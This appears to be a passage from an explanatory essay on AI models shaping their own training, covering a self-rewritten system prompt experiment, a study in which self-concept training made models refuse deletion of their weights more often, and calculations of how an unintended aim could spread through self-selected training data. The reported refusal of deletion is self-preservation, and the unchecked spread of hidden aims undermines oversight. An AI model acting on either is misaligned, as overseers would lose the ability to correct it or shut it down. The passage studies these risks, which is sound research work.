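In these systems, the model chooses its own exercises, but it is trained on a reward that people chose. Absolute Zero, for example, could move from sorting lists to processing text, but it could not change its reward to favor elegant programs over correct answers. Autotelic agents, which generate their own goals, can have the same limit. A model that grades its own work and trains on the best of it has more influence over its training, but it is still applying people's standard if they wrote the grading instructions.

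The closest experiment to letting models choose what to value is *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, by Stroganov (2026), in which six models rewrote their own system prompts. A model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. In 18 of the 54 runs, the instructions included the sentence "There is no assigned goal." Both Claude models always chose to stop, whereas GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. All six models wrote prompts that valued honesty, clarity and curiosity, and in one run these values remained after a hundred revisions.

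The models may only have written down values that training had already given them. Stroganov also measured what the prompts stated, which may differ from how the models would act. Because only the prompts changed, deleting a file would have removed the chosen values.

Training on statements of this kind can affect a model's later choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on descriptions of what the models are, without any examples of preferences or actions. Models trained to identify with their weights refused to let someone delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to identify with a goal refused to give it up only 8 points more often. The researchers wrote these descriptions, so the experiment shows that training can install such an attachment but not that a model would choose one. A direct test would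 train models on prompts they wrote for themselves and then see how they act with an empty prompt.

A tendency could also enter the weights by accident. After Liu and Han switched from shared random draws to separate seeds, one of their models still opened 46% of texts with a phrase that the shared draws had favoured.

The mathematics of model collapse roughly predicts how often an aim would spread by chance. Suppose 1% of a model's texts express some aim, and each new model trains only on 2,100 texts from the previous one and expresses the aim at the rate found in those texts. The share then drifts up or down at random until the aim appears in every text or in none. The aim's chance of taking over equals its starting share, 1%, and a takeover would typically take about 4,000 rounds.

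Selection could work much faster. If the process that picks training texts were 10% more likely to pick a text with the aim than one without it, the odds of the aim appearing would grow by a tenth each round, and its share would rise from 1% to half in about 48 rounds. This could happen even if the reward were not based on the aim. Checking only final answers barely restricts the reasoning before them, and Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally wrote reasoning they found concerning. If an aim in such reasoning happened to appear with correct answers more often than with wrong ones, training would reinforce both the aim and the correct answers.
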